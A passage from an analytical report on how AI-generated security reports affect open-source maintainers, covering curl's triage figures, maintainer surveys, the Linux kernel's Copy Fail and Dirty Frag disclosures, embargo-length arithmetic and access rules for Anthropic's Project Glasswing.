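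In the final count, 5 of the 45 reports (11 per cent) identified vulnerabilities, and 41 (91 per cent) identified something wrong in the code. The 11 per cent rate is below curl's average for the year, though the project had also begun to apply a stricter standard. Anthropic's overall true-positive rate of 94.2 per cent is closer in kind to the 91 per cent figure because, as Cornelißen notes, it counts flaws as valid even if maintainers decline to fix them. Stenberg found the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

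One report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw the report warned about. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but in most cases someone had to work through a long text and write the fix. By 18 November the team had judged all 45, with 11 of the bugs still to fix, but had not yet looked at the other 23.

Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. He also thought that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately if Anthropic had not, so leaving might not save much work.

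## What surveys of maintainers show

Stenberg knows how busy curl's security team is because the project counts its reports. Nobody has such a count for open source as a whole. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that six people writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, say figures covering all projects are hard to collect because each project runs itself. Evidence on whether curl is typical therefore comes mostly from questionnaires.

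### AI contributions and burnout

The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers for *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai. Red Hat sponsored the report, with support from OpenSSF, LF AI & Data (another Linux Foundation body) and Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners' channels, including Red Hat's, according to Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*.

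Among maintainers, 59 per cent said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived, rising to 69 per cent on large projects (more than 50 contributors). Respondents estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) were "AI slop", and 31 per cent on large projects. Among maintainers of large projects, 64 per cent said reviews now took longer, 63 per cent were worried about burnout and 60 per cent about the quality of contributions.

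Burnout is the top concern on large projects by only three percentage points, a small lead in a survey this size. A question about AI policies drew 119 answers. If about as many people answered the question on concerns, and half of them ran large projects, three points would be two people. Even a random sample of 119 has a margin of error of about nine points, and the margin is wider for large projects alone, so the gap between 59 and 69 per cent may be chance too. It is safer to say that both burnout and poor contributions worry most of the large-project maintainers who answered.

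The 25 per cent figure comes from 111 people's estimates, not a count of pull requests. It is also unclear what they were estimating, because the sources describe slop differently. The Linux Foundation's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, equates it with low quality. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post by Carter, the foundation's head of research, describes submissions that are both low-quality and AI-generated. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, uses the phrase "low quality or AI-generated". A bad handwritten patch would count under the press release's definition but not Carter's, and a good patch written with AI would count only under Zorz's. The report's web page omits the word "estimated" and adds that slop is driving burnout to the top,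 a causal claim that one round of answers can't establish.

If the figure is a plain average of the answers, it also gives a quiet project as much weight as a busy one. Suppose one project gets ten pull requests a month, one of them slop, and another gets 1,000, 400 of them slop. The two maintainers' estimates would average 25 per cent, but about 40 per cent of all the pull requests would be slop.

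People who use AI told the foundation that it cut the time they spend on reviews by more than 40 per cent. This and the longer reviews on large projects can both be true, because the number of changes may have grown. A reviewer who spends 40 per cent less time on each change will work longer hours if the number of changes grows by more than two-thirds. The foundation's summaries give the share of maintainers who saw growth but not the amount.

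The survey has a more basic limitation as a test of whether curl is typical, because its slop figure covers pull requests rather than security reports. A pull request is usually a public proposal that a maintainer can leave open for months without endangering anyone, whereas a security report often comes with a deadline. Invented security reports had almost stopped at curl by the spring of 2026, but respondents to the Linux Foundation's study, published that October, still estimated that a quarter of pull requests were slop. Curl may be unusual, or AI may have improved security reports faster than ordinary contributions.

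A project's size also doesn't show how many people can handle a security report. curl would presumably count as large by the foundation's measure, but its security team has seven people.

Contributors described their own work more favourably than maintainers did. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. About one in five said they never tell a project that they used AI. These answers are hard to reconcile with the maintainers' estimates, but a careless minority may send most of the slop, or people who send it may be less likely to answer Linux Foundation surveys. In April, CNCF (2026) published early results from its own survey, which was still open. Over half of respondents wanted contributors to always disclose AI use, and another 20 per cent wanted disclosure in specific cases.

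### Security staff and their backlogs

The second Linux Foundation study, *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), deals more directly with vulnerabilities but less with maintainers. In the summer of 2026 the foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The study's sponsors were OpenSSF, LF AI & Data and ActiveState, which sells vetted open-source components. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said they were shipping code faster than security review could keep up, and ActiveState based the headline of its announcement, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than Security Can Review It* (2026), on that finding.

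Abby Kearns, ActiveState's chief executive, gives more of the results in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Sixty per cent said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, and 16 per cent said the opposite. Each component brings its own updates. Eighty-three per cent were concerned about the extra maintenance from a high volume of updates, but only 44 per cent felt prepared for it, and 43 per cent were already dealing with it.

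Respondents also gave reasons for putting off fixes, most often the risk of breaking something (28 per cent) and lack of time (22 per cent). In the thumbnail example, these are the people at the hospital and the phone maker, who already have a fix and are deciding when to install it. If many of them wait because they fear an outage, a finder who shortens the deadline will not make them safer, and may leave them exposed for longer after the details come out.

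Among teams with a dedicated role or group for AI threats, 43 per cent fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23 per cent of other teams. Only 30 per cent of teams have such a role, which implies that roughly 29 per cent of all teams fix most new alerts right away. The foundation describes the link between dedicated roles and feeling prepared as a correlation. Company size could help explain it, since large companies can afford both a dedicated role and more people to install updates.

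These alerts are mostly different from the reports curl receives. An alert usually warns that a product contains a component with a known flaw, and a scanner can produce thousands with no one reporting a flaw. The foundation estimates that false positives from scanning tools increase workloads by 30 per cent, but that figure is for work on alerts, so it can't be applied to the volunteers who receive reports of new flaws.

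### Where the 60 per cent comes from

Articles about AI and open source often say that 60 per cent of maintainers are unpaid and that 60 per cent have quit or considered quitting. Both figures come from Tidelift, a company that sold support for open-source software and paid maintainers from the proceeds. Tidelift had an interest in showing that maintainers need to be paid, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

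In Tidelift's 2023 report, 60 per cent of maintainers chose "unpaid hobbyist" to describe themselves. Tidelift found the same share when it repeated the question in mid-2024 with more than 400 respondents (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). About 12 per cent of the 2024 respondents could live on their open-source income, according to Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit*. The "unpaid hobbyist" category includes people who have a salaried job elsewhere and maintain a project for free, whether or not they want to be paid.

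The figures on quitting date from late 2022, when Tidelift surveyed hundreds of maintainers and found that 22 per cent had quit maintaining a project and another 36 per cent had considered it. The question covered "one of their projects", so a person who dropped one of five counts as having quit. Wellnhofer, who gave up libxml2 in 2021 and returned a few months later, would also have counted. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists the reasons. The most common were competing priorities, at 54 per cent, and loss of interest, at 51 per cent. Burnout came third at 44 per cent, and 38 per cent said the pay did not make the work worthwhile, up from 32 per cent in the previous survey.

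Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports a total of 60 per cent for 2024. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* cites an earlier Tidelift survey that found 59 per cent. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about five points even for a random sample, so the three results are statistically indistinguishable.

Maintainers were already thinking of quitting at this rate in 2022, when hardly anyone was sending AI-written flaw reports, and in mid-2024, before the worst of curl's flood of them. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not an effect of AI, but it does suggest that maintainers had little spare capacity when the reports arrived.

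The figures have lost their dates and some of their wording as people repeated them. Resilient Cyber, a 2026 newsletter, attributes them to "Tidelift's annual survey" without giving a year. *Is AI killing open source software*, from Stormy's Corner, describes everyone who had quit or considered quitting as people who "have considered quitting". The blog post *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* repeats the numbers while recommending a report on burnout by Miranda Heath, who worked from academic literature and discussions among developers. Readers who see the figures in all three places may mistake them for separate findings.

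Tidelift's 44 per cent and the Linux Foundation's 63 per cent measure different things, so they don't show that burnout has risen. Tidelift's figure is the share who gave burnout as a reason for leaving or thinking of leaving. The Linux Foundation's is the share of maintainers on large projects who are concerned about burnout in connection with AI.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Who paid | What it mainly measured |
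|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams, for Tidelift | late 2022 | "hundreds" of maintainers | Tidelift | Pay, reasons for quitting |
| Tidelift | mid-2024 | more than 400 maintainers | Tidelift | Pay, security practices |
| Linux Foundation, AI contributions | published October 2026 | 234 contributors and maintainers | Red Hat and partners | Perceived workload, AI policies |
| Linux Foundation, security | summer 2026 | 308 security workers | OpenSSF, LF AI & Data, ActiveState | Concern and preparedness |

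### What the questions leave out

The headline results of these surveys don't include how many security reports a project receives, how many hours each report takes, or how long a flaw takes to fix. They therefore can't be used to check Stenberg's estimate of the hours per report.

The survey questions most relevant to whether maintainers can keep up are about how people divide their time. In the FOSS Contributor Survey, which the Linux Foundation's post compares with Tidelift's, contributors said they spent very little time on security. Tidelift found that paid maintainers spend more. This fits the complaint of volunteers like Wellnhofer that security work crowds out everything else, but a small share of time can mean either that few reports arrive or that nobody answers them. GitHub's Open Source Survey covers attitudes instead, and found that 82 per cent of respondents consider secure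 design important when choosing a project to use.

The headline results don't cover embargoes either, including how many maintainers have ever agreed to one, how long it lasted, or whether they met the deadline. They also don't show how many maintainers learned on publication day about a flaw in a component their project used, as happened to smaller cloud companies with Meltdown. The results therefore don't show how common the complaints of FFmpeg's volunteers are, or the praise for coordinated disclosure from large vendors. Maintainers can't discuss a current embargo, but surveys could ask them about past ones.

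Academic research may eventually fill part of the gap. Tilburg University's *Understanding the Negative Impact of AI on Open Source Software Development Communities* describes a project that will combine GitHub data with surveys and interviews to study how the upkeep of AI-assisted code affects maintainers, a subject the university calls underexamined. The project has not yet produced results. Combining survey answers with GitHub data is the right approach because it would show whether the maintainers who feel most overloaded have the longest queues.

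### Who does not answer

Surveys are most likely to miss the most serious cases of maintainers failing to keep up, because some projects have no maintainer left to respond. For example, libxslt lost its maintainer in 2025, which left nobody to answer a survey. People who have given up entirely are also unlikely to read a foundation's newsletter, so Tidelift's 22 per cent leaves out many of those who quit for good.

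Active maintainers may not have time to answer surveys. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* took 15 to 20 minutes, according to its front page. For a volunteer who has three hours a week for curl's security team, 20 minutes is a ninth of that time. The foundation offered respondents a discount on its training courses and exams, which is worth more to someone building a career in cloud computing than to a retired programmer who maintains a small library.

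On the other hand, angry people have a reason to answer, so the bias could run either way. If 30 per cent of maintainers are overwhelmed and they are twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they will make up 46 per cent of the sample. If they are half as likely, they will make up 18 per cent. Nobody can tell which way a survey is biased without knowing who ignored the invitation, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not help.

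Geography adds to the problem. The foundation offered its questionnaire in English, simplified Chinese and Japanese, but a maintainer in Brazil or Nigeria must first hear about it from an American foundation or its partners, then answer in English. These maintainers matter for embargoes because people outside the usual networks are less likely to know someone who can vouch for them on a private list. Chinese maintainers could say whether the 2021 reporting rules have changed whom they tell first.

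The foundation didn't ask for names or employers. That probably made respondents more candid, but it also means no one can check their answers against a project's public records or tell whether several of them work on the same software.

### Are maintainers overwhelmed?

The surveys support a modest version of the claim that maintainers cannot keep up. Many respondents were unpaid and had considered quitting before AI reports became common. Most 2026 respondents said that contributions were growing, and most of those on large projects also said that reviews were taking longer. Tidelift, the Linux Foundation and CNCF recruited respondents in different ways, so the general pattern of strain is unlikely to come only from who was on one organisation's mailing list.

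The maintainers of curl and OpenSSL have received more security reports than they could handle, and Stenberg's informal poll suggests that others have too, but the surveys don't show that this is true of most maintainers. Projects like curl and OpenSSL attract finders because so many people use them. A small library might get one report a year, or it might get thirty next month if somebody runs a scanner on it.

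A survey would largely show whether maintainers can keep up if it asked how many private security reports their project received last month, how many hours each took, how many hours they had available, and how old the oldest unread report is. A maintainer who received two reports, spent three hours on each, and had ten hours available can keep up with security reports, but may still be exhausted by the rest of their work.

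## The Linux kernel, the distributions and the Copy Fail disclosure

Openwall records the dates of embargoes handled through its private mailing list for operating-system distributions. Openwall (2026) counts 139 that began between January and October 2026, with a median length of 6.73 days. Copy Fail, a flaw that let any user of an affected Linux machine take full control of it, is not in that record. Nobody warned the distributions through the list before the finder published the flaw on 29 April.

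### Two private channels

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and isolates users and programs from one another. Linus Torvalds, who started it in 1991, still decides what goes into the main version. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat ship their own copies and add fixes on their own schedules.

Someone who finds a kernel flaw writes to the developers responsible for that part of the code and usually copies in the kernel security team. The team is a handful of core developers who work on it as individuals. They are not allowed to tell even their employers about a flaw before it is resolved, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work*. This independence has let the team keep working even though its members live under different governments.

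Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, described the team's job in the mailing-list thread *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*. The members check a report, bring in the right developer and get a fix into Torvalds's version as soon as possible. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," Kroah-Hartman wrote. The team makes no announcements, and has worked this way almost since it began in 2005.

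Distributions hear of a flaw early only if the finder also writes to Openwall's list. Openwall requires anyone with a kernel flaw to tell the kernel team first and wait for the fix. The finder must then propose a publication date and, on that date, post to the public oss-security list with enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too. The finder can post demonstration code up to 30 days later. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in public code, but makes an exception for the kernel.

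| | Kernel security team | Distributions list |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A few core developers, as individuals | Security staff of vetted distributions |
| Purpose | Get a fix into the main kernel | Prepare updates for users |
| Longest embargo | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | 14 days |
| Clock starts | When the fix is ready for release | At the first message to the list |
| Announcement | None | The finder posts details publicly |

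If a finder writes to the kernel maintainers and the distributions on the first day, the distributions' 14-day embargo may run out before a fix exists. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* therefore strongly recommends leaving the distributions out until the maintainers have accepted a fix. After that, the finder decides whether to warn the distributions.

### Copy Fail, March to May 2026

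The security company Theori found Copy Fail with its AI tool, Xint Code, in about an hour. The flaw was a logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code and had been in Linux since 2017. According to Theori (2026), an attacker could also use it to break out of a container, an isolated space cloud companies use to separate customers, and take over the whole server.

Theori reported the flaw on 23 March, and the fix went into the main kernel on 1 April. The flaw received a CVE number on 22 April, according to UCLA's staff notice *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026). On 25 April a kernel developer added CVSS scores to the records of 168 kernel flaws, including a score of 7.8 for this one.

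On 29 April Theori published the flaw with working demonstration code, before the major distributions had fixed kernels ready. The next day UCLA told its staff that most distributions released since 2017 were affected and that attacks had begun. Theori announced the same day that vendors were sending out emergency updates. On 1 May CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies until 15 May to install a fix, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026).

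By then, the corrected code had been public for 28 days. If Theori had used the distributions list for the full 14 days that Openwall allows, the list's members would have known about the flaw by 15 April.

### Who should have told the distributions?

Brian Pak, Theori's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had given the kernel team a working exploit and learned only later that the team does not automatically pass such details on. Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, quoted Pak and concluded that the team had known from the start how serious the flaw was.

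Kroah-Hartman could not remember whether the report included an exploit, because hundreds or thousands of other reports had arrived since. He said an exploit would have made no difference, since the team would not have told anyone. He had earlier pointed out that Copy Fail was one of the few kernel flaws to receive a CVSS score, and advised people who paid a distribution for support to ask it why it had missed that signal.

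Alexander Peslyak, who founded Openwall and writes as Solar Designer, checked whether the score was a useful signal. Peslyak (2026) found 168 records scored on 25 April, with scores from 7.1 to 9.8. Copy Fail was near the bottom of that range because an attacker must already have an account on the machine. He called the scores "usual noise, with little signal in there". He asked the kernel team to warn the distributions directly, about a week before publication, in cases where it knows that a flaw will attract wide attention.

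He also thought the decision had partly been Theori's, but would not blame the company, because both groups' instructions discouraged finders. Qualys, another security company, had announced in March that it would stop using the distributions list for kernel flaws because it could no longer reconcile the two sets of rules. It had found the list clearly useful, since members tested the patches and had their updates ready.

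Emily Shepherd (2026), another participant in the discussion, was frustrated that Theori had not followed the process, but thought the process made such a failure inevitable. An outsider who has helped by reporting a bug must identify the right developers, watch for the fix, decide whether to tell the distributions and request a CVE number. The resulting CVE record described the code change without mentioning what an attacker could do. Shepherd wanted all reports to go to one address, whose staff would handle the rest.

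Shepherd is right that the kernel developers are better placed than a first-time reporter to know who needs a warning. But her plan would give more work to a few people who already receive hundreds of reports. Peslyak's request would take less work, since it needs only one message for each of a small number of flaws. The kernel team objects that early notice of any kind makes everyone less secure. Its members also answer to several governments, which is a good reason not to choose whom to favour. That reason is weaker for a list that already exists, has strict rules and would have received the Copy Fail report if the finder had known to send it there.

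The team's position also implies that distributions should install every kernel fix without trying to pick out the dangerous ones. The volume of fixes supports this. In a July discussion of 432 kernel CVE records on the oss-security mailing list, Jan Schaumann concluded that ranking individual kernel changes was not feasible (quoted in Alsawaf, 2026). But a hospital normally has to restart a server to run a new kernel, so it still needs to know which updates are urgent.

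Finders used the distributions list more after Copy Fail. Openwall recorded three embargoes on kernel flaws from January to April and 14 from May to October. Embargoes on all software also rose, from about 10 a month to 17, so publicity about Copy Fail can explain only part of the increase. Qualys brought a kernel flaw to the list again on 15 July, despite its announcement in March.

### What a public fix gives away

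Eight days after Copy Fail, the distributions did get advance warning of other flaws, but one became public less than four hours later. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had reported a pair of related flaws called Dirty Frag to the kernel team on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the network developers' mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May he gave the distributions the details and asked for a five-day embargo. Someone else published one of the flaws with an exploit the same day. The distributions agreed to end the embargo, although one flaw still had no fix.

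The publisher, who uses the name _SiCK, had never heard of the embargo. He had read the fix in the kernel's public code after another researcher pointed out that it resembled Copy Fail, and had worked out an attack from it. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that he used no AI and quotes him as saying, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". James thanked him for correcting the record, and thought the episode showed how quickly people now get from a fix to an exploit. A week later another kernel embargo, planned to last until 20 May, ended after three and a half hours.

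InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can do the same with any public clue, so embargoes protect less than they did and projects must fix and release faster. Kernel developers keep the descriptions of their fixes brief, which helps to hide a security fix among thousands of routine changes. This works much less well against software that can examine every change than against a person who has time to read only a few. Project Zero reached a similar conclusion when it dropped its 30 extra days for installing fixes.

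Copy Fail is evidence on the other side. Its fix was public for 28 days before Theori's announcement, and the reports of attacks came after the announcement. But an attacker who had noticed the fix earlier would have had good reason to keep quiet, so this is weak evidence that nobody noticed it. After the announcement, many people went looking for similar fixes, which probably explains why Dirty Frag's fix stayed unnoticed for only about a week.

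The kernel's rules already offer a way to avoid the exposed period. A finder can ask the kernel security team to hold a finished fix for up to seven days, and can tell the distributions once the maintainers have accepted it. If Theori had done both, the distributions could have released updates on the day the fix became public. Instead, anyone able to read kernel code had a month's head start over system administrators who depended on a distribution.

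### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

An embargo hides a flaw only until somebody else finds it, and kernel developers began to see this happen often in the spring of 2026. Kroah-Hartman said different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix, according to iTnews. On 17 May Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with enormous duplication, in a post quoted by GamingOnLinux (*Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security list almost entirely unmanageable*, 2026). A private list makes the duplication worse because finders can't see that someone else has already reported the same flaw. Torvalds called using a private list for such reports "a waste of time for everybody involved", according to Tom's Hardware.

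Other projects have also received duplicate reports. Three finders reported the same flaw to OpenSSL within 20 days. Christopher Robinson, now also chief technology officer of the Linux Foundation's response group Akrites, told Infosecurity Magazine he estimated that 30 per cent of the thousands of reports Akrites received in its first two months were duplicates. At that rate, every 1,000 reports would cover 700 flaws and include 300 repeats, so at most 43 per cent of the flaws had a second finder. The share would be lower if some flaws were reported more than twice.

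The company ROI AI doubted that duplicates were common, because none of the dozen or so flaws it had reported to one project had been identified as a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer AI-written reports, so the lack of such replies was little evidence that duplicates were rare. He put more trust in the accounts of people who enter the reports into a bug tracker. All these accounts are still mostly impressions, and they concern some of the most heavily examined software in the world.

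The kernel project changed its rules in the same month. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, drafted the new guidance in *[PATCH v3 0/3] Documentation*, based on discussions within the security team. The previous version let finders go straight to a public list if anyone with a widely available scanning tool could find the same flaw. The new version says anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The finder should mention having code that triggers the bug but not post it, so that maintainers can ask for it privately.

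The guidance also asks for short reports in plain text, a tested way to reproduce the bug and, preferably, a tested fix. Reports that don't meet these requests may get no answer. Most reports sent to the security team had turned out to describe ordinary bugs, and the private list is now meant for urgent flaws that an attacker could easily use against many people. Finders who are unsure whether a flaw qualifies should still report it privately.

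Theori found Copy Fail with AI, so under the May guidance it would have sent its first report to a public list on 23 March, without the exploit. The distributions would have known about the bug 37 days sooner than they did, but attackers would also have known, nine days before a fix existed.

### Ninety days against seven

If other people find a flaw at an average rate *r*, the chance that at least one of them finds it within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). For the years before AI tools, assume a 10 per cent chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year, which makes *r* about 0.105 a year. The chance of rediscovery is then 2.6 per cent over a 90-day embargo. Over a seven-day embargo, close to the median on the distributions list, it is 0.2 per cent.

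If the chance of discovery is instead 50 per cent in each 30-day period, the flaw has a 12.5 per cent chance (½ × ½ × ½) of staying undiscovered through a 90-day embargo. The table adds two more rates, and all four are assumptions rather than measurements.

| Assumed chance that someone else finds the flaw | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in a year | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
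| 50% in 90 days | 5% | 21% | 50% |
| 50% in 30 days | 15% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 50% in a week | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |

At the slowest rate, the length of an embargo hardly matters. At the two middle rates, a 90-day embargo will often fail and a seven-day one will usually hold. If the kernel documentation is right that duplicate reports often arrive on the same day, even a week is too long for the flaws they describe.

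Akrites' figure gives a rough check. If a flaw has a 50 per cent chance of being found again within 90 days, 37 per cent of flaws would have a second finder within 60 days. If it has that chance within 30 days, 75 per cent would. Akrites' maximum of 43 per cent is closer to the slower rate, but the true rate could be higher, because flaws reported late in its first two months had little time to be reported again, and Akrites doesn't hear from attackers or from finders who report elsewhere.

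The formula also treats every flaw alike, but some are much easier to find than others. Two researchers who run the same model on the same code tend to find the same easy flaws first. The average can therefore be a poor guide to a particular embargo.

### Should projects stop using embargoes?

Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, started the debate in April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that maintainers were using public AI services to write fixes for embargoed flaws, because their operators may train on what users type.

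In a second message the next day, Stanley gave three practical reasons for publishing reports immediately. So many were arriving that managing them in private led to more accidents, which broke embargoes before the distributions had enough warning. Overloaded developers were turning to public AI services despite the secrecy. The wider community could help with a public report, while only a few exhausted people could work on an embargoed one. These reasons concern the maintainers' workload and would apply even if nobody else ever found the flaw. Only the argument about rediscovery depends on how many finders there are.

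Bachmeyer adds that secrecy can delay the fix, so an embargo that also fails to keep attackers out makes users less safe. Coopersmith, whom Bachmeyer quotes, listed the Linux kernel and three DNS servers (programs that translate website names into network addresses) as projects whose maintainers seemed to agree with Stanley.

Several replies addressed the worry about AI services. Some business contracts forbid the operator to learn from a customer's prompts, though Stanley wasn't sure that operators could be trusted to comply. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than Stanley's own 90-day limit. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted by iTnews, made the same point about the distributions' 14 days. A model trained on embargoed prompts is therefore unlikely to reveal a flaw to someone else before the embargo ends. Two people could still find the same flaw with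 the same model even if it has learned nothing from either of them, so the concern about rediscovery remains.

Dahlman's other argument is harder to answer. AI has made finding and reporting flaws much less work, but it hasn't reduced the work of fixing them as quickly, and shorter embargoes don't change that. If a project takes 14 days to write a fix, publishing the report on the first day gives attackers 14 days to exploit the flaw, unless the publicity speeds up the fix.

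A rough calculation shows how much faster a public fix would have to be. If attackers find a secret flaw at a rate *a* and the fix takes *T* days, they can exploit it for an average of *T* − (1 − e^(−*aT*))/*a* days before it is fixed. Suppose a fix takes 14 days in private and seven with public help. Publication then exposes users for seven days. An embargo exposes them for an average of about two days if attackers have a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw in 30 days, and 6.4 days if they have that chance in a week. At the old rate of 10 per cent a year, the average is about 40 minutes.

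So even if publication halves the repair time, it is no safer on average unless attackers would otherwise find the flaw within about a week. This rate counts only discovery by attackers, while most duplicate reports come from people who want the flaw fixed. However, a public report lets administrators switch off the affected feature before a fix exists, and leaving out the exploit may slow attackers down. GNOME's experience also suggests that some flaws never get fixed while they are kept private.

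The rate also varies greatly between projects. Many researchers run AI tools on the kernel. Far fewer are likely to examine the thumbnail library, so a flaw there may stay unknown for months, and few outsiders would help its two volunteers if they published the report. The kernel's rule would probably harm that library's users. ROI AI argues that private reports let maintainers work on their own timetable, which is most convincing for a project this small.

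A project could instead keep a flaw secret until a second report arrives. Bachmeyer suggests that a duplicate report shows the flaw is easy to find and already half public, so it could be the signal to end the embargo and speed up the fix. This approach would not require guessing the rate, and it would treat the kernel and the thumbnail library differently without separate rules. But it would miss an attacker who found the flaw and told nobody.

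Stanley kept using embargoes but decided to continue reminding colleagues to avoid them unless necessary and to be careful with public AI services. OpenStack sent the distributions list about two dozen more embargoed reports between his message and the end of October. BIND, one of the DNS servers Coopersmith named, also still uses the list but gives the distributions only one or two days' notice before publishing.

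## Project Glasswing: who was inside

Security staff on the distributions' private list learn of flaws one at a time, usually about a week before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave some 50 organisations a broader advantage through Project Glasswing, with early use of a model that finds unreported flaws. The programme again raised the question of who should get early access, and this time the American government helped answer it.

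### A means of finding flaws

Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and concluded that only the most skilled people could match it at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April. By then the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model off the market and let selected defenders run it on their own code and on open-source software.

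An ordinary embargo covers one secret, which everyone learns on publication day. Glasswing's members learned different things depending on what they scanned, and there was no publication day when outsiders would catch up. Each serious finding could also start its own embargo. If the phone maker in the thumbnail example had been a member, it could have scanned the image library, found a flaw and written to the two volunteers, who would then have faced the usual decisions about deadlines and early notice. The hospital would eventually have received the fix, but it could not have used the model to look for flaws in software it had written itself.

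Anthropic can switch off a user's access to a model, but nobody can take back the details of a leaked flaw. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels shortly after the launch, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Switching off their access would not erase anything they had already found.

### Who got in

Anthropic announced twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Many had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that it said "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It promised members up to $100 million in free use.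 After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

This criterion follows the first standard of fairness, under which early notice goes to those who can fix the flaw. Most of the eleven make products that other companies depend on. JPMorganChase, the only bank at the launch, fits less well because a bank writes software mainly for itself. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY said on their next earnings calls that they had since gained access, according to S&P Global (2026).

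The White House blocked Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations for part of the spring. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had the secure facilities and monitoring to support so many users. The administration's own National Security Agency was already using Mythos by then.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members came partly from industries the first group had barely covered, including power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

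Like the second standard, that test is based on how many people a flaw would harm, but it still gives access to whoever maintains the code. A hospital serving one city would fail it, while the company that sells the hospital its records system might pass. Small vendors do badly under it, because a company with a few thousand customers can't affect 100 million people, however poor its code is.

Anthropic's announcement named none of the 150. Several known members had also invested in Anthropic, including Samsung, the chipmaker SK hynix and Amazon, its largest investor. All three plausibly meet the stated test, so their investments are weak evidence of favouritism. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's choices the way they can check those for the distributions' list, whose admission rules Openwall publishes.

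### What members could tell others

At first Anthropic required members to keep their findings inside the programme. It told reporters that members had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target them if their participation became known (Quartz, 2026).

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House commission on AI, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 18 May. He wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able, after suitable vetting, to tell smaller hospitals with similar software what the model had found. He also asked OpenAI to adopt the same approach in its own restricted programme.

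Anthropic announced looser terms the same day, and Rep. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had begun sending members the new terms the week before, so the letter can't have prompted the revision, though it may have hastened the announcement. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had also been pressing privately for looser terms.

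Under the new terms, members may say that they belong to Glasswing and may share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public. They must still allow time for a fix and leave out details that would help an attacker.

The terms permit sharing but do not require it. A bank that finds a flaw in payment software can warn rivals that use it, or it can protect its own systems and leave the software's maker to warn them. Some American banks passed findings on to community and regional banks outside the programme. Others may not have shared theirs, and nobody outside could tell.

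The revision also let some 50 organisations each decide whom they could responsibly tell. National rules complicate these decisions further. If a member warns a company that sells the affected product in China, that company must report the flaw to MIIT within two days.

### Europe asks for access

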